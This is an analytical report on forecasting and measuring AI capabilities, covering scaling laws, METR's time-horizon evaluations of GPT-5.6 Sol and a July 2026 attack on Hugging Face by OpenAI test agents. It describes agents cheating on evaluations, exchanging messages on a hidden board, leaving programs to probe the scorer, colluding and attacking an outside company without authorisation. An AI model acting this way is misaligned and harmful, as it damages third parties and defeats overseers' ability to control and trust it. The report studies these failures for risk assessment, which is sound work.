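The estimate would be rough, because the formula treats the steps as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true even of the digits in a sum. The formula also assumes that the model cannot correct a mistake. If a model notices each failed step and gets one fresh attempt at it, its chance of completing a step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, since both attempts fail only one time in a hundred. Its success rate over 30 steps then rises from 4% to 74%, with no improvement in the underlying skill. An assessor who measured the steps correctly but did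 not think of retries would underestimate the success rate by a factor of about 17.

All of this works only for tasks that somebody has thought of. Schaeffer and colleagues smoothed the curves by choosing better metrics for tasks that were already in a benchmark, with agreed answers. Nobody can do that for a task that isn't on the list. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on an adapted version of GPT-3. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. A test of how well the model narrated fantasy stories would have missed this, however finely the testers graded it.

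### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Since 2024 researchers have worked on predicting larger models' test scores from smaller models, and they disagree about how far this is possible. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explained why scores are hard to predict even on simple multiple-choice tests. Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right one a probability of 10% and the wrong one 5%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 20% and the wrong one 25%, so it answers incorrectly even though its loss on the right answer has improved. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

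They measured this effect on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one benchmark of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the listed wrong ones, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

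A less technical check is to count how often the forecasts work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested models. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved along a smooth curve that a forecaster could extend. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to support a forecast. Small differences in set-up also mattered. One common-sense test gave a smooth curve in one team's data but an irregular one in data from another team, which had offered the models fewer answer choices.

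The 39% figure is not a general success rate, because Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two projects. They also think that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by another team, lends this some support. It concludes that benchmark accuracy does scale predictably with compute, and proposes a formula that predicts accuracy directly from compute.

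*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula, training it on the records of openly available models to predict how each model's scores would develop. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. That is a good result, but an average can hide a large error on the task an assessor cares about. If a forecaster were wrong by 1.5 points on 65 tasks and by 34 points on the last one, the average error would be about the same.

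Forecasts of combined scores have the same weakness. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted the score of a model left out of its calculations. For each of 17 tasks, it estimated the loss on the answers from the compute, and the accuracy from that loss. It then averaged the accuracies and adjusted the result to match a wider set of tests. The predicted score was 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865. The forecast was very close, but it was of an aggregate, and the model had used about 1/250 of the compute that GPT-3 used in 2020.

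Hard tasks need a different approach because small models score zero on all of them, which gives a forecaster no trend to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) get information from models that cannot yet solve a problem by giving them an expert's written solution and recording the probability they assign to each token. A model that could not have found the decisive step on its own may still assign it a high probability after seeing the earlier steps.

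A combination of these measurements ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues used early results from training to forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with roughly half the error of other methods. This is probably the most useful of these methods for predicting dangerous abilities that no model has yet. However, it requires an expert who can write out the solution, so it only works for tasks that somebody has already described.

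### Which compute to count

Even with a perfect scaling law, forecasters could only predict what follows from a given amount of compute. They also have to know how much compute there will be and what developers will use it for, and this has become harder. The early scaling laws dealt with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements now come increasingly from work done after this stage. Developers refine models for particular tasks and let them use more computing power while answering, so that they can work through intermediate steps first. The gains have been particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also links the ability of newer "reasoning" models to carry out long tasks to more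 reinforcement learning and to searching for answers at the time of use.

So a finished model no longer has a single level of ability that goes with its size. The same model may fail a task when given a minute to work and succeed when given a day. A developer who allows it little work during testing could miss an ability that a customer who allows more will find. The model with retries, whose success rate rose from 4% to 74%, is a simple example.

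Wei and colleagues had already shown how far such techniques can move a threshold. GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ training operations before it could add four- or five-digit numbers from a few examples. Another team trained models to write out their working, which began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 3,500 times fewer. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the second team trained its models specifically for addition. But a regulator who tested arithmetic only in models trained with more than 10²³ operations would have missed the smaller ones.

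Techniques can also be emergent. For example, asking a model to reason step by step only began to beat ordinary prompting at about 10²³ training operations. Developers who had tried it only on a small model could reasonably have dropped it as useless.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to account for some of this. They collected results for thousands of models and estimated, for each amount of pre-training compute, a score that only about 2% of finished models exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, this score was 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. They fitted the curve of these scores to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended share of about 98%. In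 mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

Their explanation fits the growing importance of later training. Models straight out of pre-training were already close to the best finished models on tests of knowledge, but well below them in mathematics and following instructions, which left room for better methods to raise those scores at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training recipe or architecture could move the curve again.

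They also deliberately limited their test to the range of compute that both old and new models covered. The test shows that a curve from one period often holds for models of similar size a few months later, which is useful to anyone planning a model of that size. It gives no evidence about models larger than all those in the data, whose new abilities are most likely to surprise people.

Outsiders may not know where the largest models belong on such a curve. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute when it announced the model in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues had to use estimates of pre-training compute. In their data, all versions of a base model have the same estimate, however much further training each has had. The curve does not include the compute used for reinforcement learning or for producing each answer.

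### How forecasts have turned out

People have also forecast AI progress directly, by judgement, and the record is mixed. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers a survey about five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right for research engineering and very hard mathematics, and fairly close for operating a computer and repairing software. For Cybench, a set of hacking problems, it was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects this was partly because people judged by how difficult the benchmark looked instead of extending the existing trend. Cybench was also the benchmark most obviously connected to harm, although with only five benchmarks that may be a coincidence.

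The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has found errors in the same direction. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites an earlier paper in which both AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction in general, underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reading. The institute's current panel gave low median forecasts for the hard section of a competitive programming benchmark, but the medians don't show how many forecasters expected rapid progress. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

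Aggregate measures have been much steadier. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year on data up to December 2025, and by 14 points a year on data up to the start of September 2026. Between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the pace was about 16 points a year. A forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted later scores well, but could not have worked out from it how good the next model would be at breaking into computers.

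The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked that ability separately. It measures the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, as METR, an American research organisation, does for software work. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, as it reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend, and its set of tasks is narrow.

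These revisions can upset practical plans. Suppose a company's security team is prepared for models that can do one-hour hacking tasks and wants to be ready before models can do eight-hour tasks, which are three doublings away. In November 2025, the team would have expected to have 24 months. Three months later, the estimate for that whole interval would have fallen to about 14 months. Given the two models that followed, even 14 months may have been too long.

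## Capabilities: measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

Testers may be unable to establish how capable a model is even after it has been trained. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. METR's staff had access to the finished model and its unedited reasoning, and they used a set of tasks on which they had already tested earlier models. Their three estimates of how long a task the model could complete were about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and they did not consider any of these estimates robust.

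### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people complete a task in 4, 6 and 9 hours, METR records its length as six hours, because 6 is the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

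The model then attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. It works through a harness, the software that passes it instructions, lets it use tools and returns the results. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had enough tokens to finish.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. One way to write the curve is:

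P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the runs. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is 50%. For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve gives:

| Human time | Chance of success |
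| --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

A model's results can be very uneven across tasks of similar length, which a single time horizon doesn't show. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An assessor therefore can't assume that the model has a 50% chance of completing a particular two-hour task. Horizons also differ greatly between fields, and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

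The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An 11-hour horizon could then really be about 5 hours or about 25. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so this uncertainty matters less for following the trend than for making decisions about a single model.

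A task's difficulty for a model does not always rise in step with the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does, and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

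### Three estimates from the same runs

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task does not allow. On its standard harness, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended mainly on how METR scored those runs.

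| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

For comparison, 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work.

METR normally gives a model no credit for a run in which it cheated, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. This may underestimate the model, since it might have succeeded without cheating. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It also makes the model's record look better than it is if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult.

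Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in two, and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers discard those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. More attempts would not settle which rate to use.

Even the models' ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 71 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, which METR had put at about 12 hours. METR also believes that the prompts in a harness and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change to the instructions might have changed all three estimates.

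### Where the tasks run out

Few of METR's tasks take people 16 hours or longer. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation, and small differences on the longest tasks can have a very large effect on it. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks. Drawing METR's curve through those two success rates gives:

| Successes in 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
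| --- | --- |
| 14 | About 30 hours |
| 15 | 64 hours |
| 16 | About 280 hours |

One more success raises the estimate from 64 hours to 280. METR fits the curve to many more runs than this, but it has the same difficulty when a model succeeds at most of the tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to bracket a model's ability, testers need some tasks it can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

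METR reached this limit again in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This was because the suite had too few tasks that were hard enough, not because of cheating.

Another team had the same trouble with a different set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what OpenAI's next flagship model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to the top of the range on these tasks, and the testers could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra had probably beaten this forecast, but they couldn't tell by how much.

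Adding longer tasks helps for a while. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a suite that can measure horizons of up to four working weeks would be too short for the best models in a little over seven months.

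METR also added open-ended tasks, which a program can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, although METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. These tasks are closer to real research, but the results depend on the judges as well as the model.

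### Two scores on the same day

The harness can matter as much as the choice of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it use OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

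OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure and describes the test as saturated. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since the standard harness doesn't favour any of them. A buyer choosing between models may prefer the lower figure, but an assessor who wants to know what the model can do at its best needs the higher one, because users can have such features too.

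If the foundation had used only its standard harness, an assessor might have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond Astra. For most models and most tests, nobody knows whether a better harness would make a similar difference.

### Lower and upper bounds

A genuine success in a test proves that the model can do the task, at least with that harness. A failure proves only that the model did not do it on that occasion. If s is one way of running a model, with a certain prompt, harness, set of tools and time limit, then the most the model can do is:

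C = the highest score(s) over all possible s

Testers can try only some of the possible set-ups, so their best result is a lower bound on C, leaving aside chance and undetected cheating. A claim that a model is safe because it can't do something requires an upper bound, and therefore some reason to believe that no untried set-up would do much better.

Chance makes the upper bound harder to establish even for a single set-up. A model that succeeds at a task 39% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of failing six times in a row. METR's six runs per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but six failures at one dangerous task would be weak evidence that the model can't do it.

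Testers can strengthen the case for an upper bound on a model's capabilities by trying hard to make it succeed. Before its main runs, METR uses a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix faults that would make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of the model. If more time, better tools and better prompts all stop raising the score, it is more plausible that the model has reached its limit. But this inference depends on how thorough the testers were, and someone may still find a better method after release.

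Undetected cheating can also undermine the lower bound, because those runs count as successes. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Deciding without an exact figure

A rough measurement is often enough to make a decision. If a lorry weighs between 8 and 15 tonnes, its driver can safely cross a bridge that holds 40. Likewise, a developer may only need to know that a model's capabilities are well below some dangerous level, which a rough upper bound can show.

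In June 2026, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. METR could not base these conclusions on the model's time horizon, because the widest interval for that estimate extended to years of work, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

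This was a reasonable conclusion for such a demanding threshold, because a model can be considerably better than its predecessors and still be far from running a research programme without people. The same evidence would be less convincing for a threshold just above what current models can do, because an argument from the trend assumes that the new model is not an exception. AISI's hacking estimates show that this assumption can be wrong, since two models in a row did much better than the trend implied. The approach also works only for thresholds that somebody has set.

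OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Results from ordinary work give another kind of upper limit, much lower than METR's horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. With METR's formula, these rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a working week for the best models on METR's new suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what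 AI can do on real research tasks.

Naam makes a good point about how useful the agents are, and it illustrates what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a model is safe. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, so a low average can hide a high success rate at one kind of work. The tasks were also whatever researchers happened to need, rather than a determined effort to find the model's limits.

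METR wrote in June that tests before release could not establish whether models were merely getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. It later got much deeper access at Anthropic, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

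Deep access to confidential evidence did not remove the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check most of METR's reasons.

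## Complexity: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by giving it one task at a time. About two weeks after METR published its results, copies of the same model took part in an attack on another company, alongside hundreds of copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. No human had told the agents to attack it. (An agent is a model that can operate tools, such as a command line, and keep working through many steps.)

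OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of secret text. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well a model can hack and what safeguards it needs before release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the protections in the versions its customers use. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

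### From a note in May to an attack in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, traces the events to training runs in the spring.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
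| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the board. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the service, which also erases the board |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests, and agents create a new board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posts them |
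| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert about its own systems and connects its agents to the attack |

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

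According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### What the agents were after

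Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in a forbidden way. This explanation differs from the one Fortune (2026) reported in late July, that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for answers that would let them pass the test.

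OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI still describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Both accounts involve cheating, but an assessor would scope the risk differently under each. A company that expects agents to steal answers can keep the answers off the internet, but that would have done little to stop agents that already had the flags and were looking for information about a scorer that did not exist.

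The evidence on motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The investigators had only six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators also could not rule out that it had misled them. Their figures for the scale of the incident are probably more reliable. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that their records covered the agents behind more than 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

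The Decoder reports that METR had called for broader investigations than this one, in which independent researchers would establish whether such behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months. The scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed covered neither question.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

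An ExploitGym agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how it is scored. Some agents got around this by leaving behind small programs that sent information to the message board once scoring had begun. An agent that did this gained nothing and could have spoiled its own result, but the other agents learned something about the scorer. A test of a single agent would probably not show this behaviour, because no other agent would be there to receive the information.

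OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A tester who had seen only the events before this message might have recorded that the model recognises the limits of its task.

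Other agents refused to take part, although they were copies of the same models. An agent's behavior could depend on the messages it had read, its task and its remaining effort. One agent with an unusually large budget became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents.

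The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

n(n − 1) / 2

| Agents | Possible pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 |

Among 1,200 agents, there are 719,400 possible pairs (1,200 × 1,199 / 2). Most of those pairs probably never exchanged a message, but a shared board made it possible, because an agent only had to find the board to reach all the others. Counting pairs also leaves out larger groups. Ten agents can form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and that count doesn't include the order in which the agents act or the outside systems they use.

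The formula overstates the testers' work. They do not have to test 719,400 pairs, because nearly all the agents were copies of two models, which can form only three kinds of pair. Testers could also learn a lot by running 100 agents together and watching them. OpenAI had in effect already done this by accident in May, when agents in its training runs started using a board.

Running many agents also makes rare discoveries almost certain. Suppose one agent in 1,000 finds a way to leave messages for the others. If a tester runs 100 agents separately, the chance that any of them finds it is about 10%. In a run with 20,000 agents, about 20 will. If the agents share a message board, every agent that reads it can use a discovery that would otherwise help only the agent that made it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and the credentials that let them into Hugging Face came from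 one of them.

### How much of this somebody had already described

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, appeared in February 2025, 17 months before the attack. It classified risks that arise only when several AI systems are involved, or that then become harder to manage or different in kind, and argued that researchers had systematically neglected them.

By June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, had a separate category for the subject, which included collusion between agents and new security vulnerabilities. One expert expected people to lose control of millions of agents whose behaviour "we never foresaw or intended". A comment in the same study mentions groups of agents coordinating cyberattacks and suggests that proper controls on deployed systems can reduce the risk. The agents that carried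 out the coordinated attack on Hugging Face a month later were still being tested and had not been deployed.

So the broad risk was not unknown. The parts of the incident had different histories:

| Part of the incident | Status before July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An agent abandons its task and cheats for a better score | Observed. Researchers had documented this for about a decade, and METR had just found a great deal of it in GPT-5.6 Sol |
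| Agents that should be separate exchange messages | Observed inside OpenAI since May, but only described in public |
| Hundreds of agents divide up the work of cheating | Described in general terms as collusion, but apparently not observed at this scale |
| Agents attack an outside company without instructions | Described. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials, though apparently without breaking into its systems |
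| Agents attack a company for clues about a scorer that does not exist | Apparently not described |

Hammond and colleagues' paper could have given OpenAI reason to test groups of agents. But OpenAI could hardly have learned from it that Hugging Face was at risk, or what the agents would try to get from Hugging Face.

Even within OpenAI, only some people knew that agents were exchanging messages. The company's responders knew about the message board on 27 June. But when OpenAI's agents caused the outage a week later, the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response, according to OpenAI's technical report.

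### The incident and NIST's twelve categories

A company that used NIST's profile in 2026 would have found parts of the incident in at least four categories.

| Category | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information security | The break-in, and the models' skill at finding weaknesses in software | An attack that no person had ordered |
| Value chain and component integration | Faults in the outside software on which the agents built their board | Harm that a developer's own agents do to another company |
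| Intellectual property | The copying of private code | The reason the agents were in a position to copy it |
| Data privacy | Any personal information in the systems they entered | The same |

Information security comes closest, but it mostly concerns attacks by humans. Although a broad reading could include an agent that starts hacking on its own, an assessor who followed the usual reading would ask which criminals might misuse the model and how to keep them out. Because the test was internal and had no outside users, the answers would have been reassuring.

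The categories on weapons, dangerous content and abusive images also deal largely with people who misuse a model or receive its output. They have no bearing on this incident, and neither do confabulation, environmental impacts, bias or information integrity. (The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they were not misleading a user.)

The Human-AI Configuration category might have covered more of the attack as NIST's April 2024 draft defined it, because that definition still included badly specified goals. NIST also cut the draft's lines on the credentials of "AI entities" and the communication between them. Those lines would have been relevant because the agents passed stolen credentials to one another on a message board.

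It is harder to say whether keeping them would have made a difference. NIST does suggest plans for responding to incidents and halting dangerous systems, and these would have applied whatever the event's category. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had an alert, knew which test it came from, and let the run continue. A better list of risks might have helped them recognise what they were seeing, but they could have stopped the run without one.

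### An unlucky combination or a failure of controls

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained impossible tasks, the models persisted with them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their goals. The report also calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation, and says they used previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

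California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have.

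OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several. Such signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, because a security team receives many alerts and most probably lead nowhere. Still, the word "rare" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. If 10,000 agents had been spread evenly over the test, about 2,200 would have faced one of those tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

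The other two conditions were not rare either. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then reinforced it. Severe forms of unauthorised communication also increased in one of these runs. A combination of three common conditions is much less surprising than one of three rare conditions, especially when the same training encourages two of them.

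In October, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent unable to solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that relays a report by Fortune, presents this as probably one of the causes. When an agent couldn't solve a task, cheating could never score lower than admitting failure, and it could score higher if it went undetected. Anyone could have worked this out from the scoring rules before the test began. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because some agents declined to cheat under the same rules.

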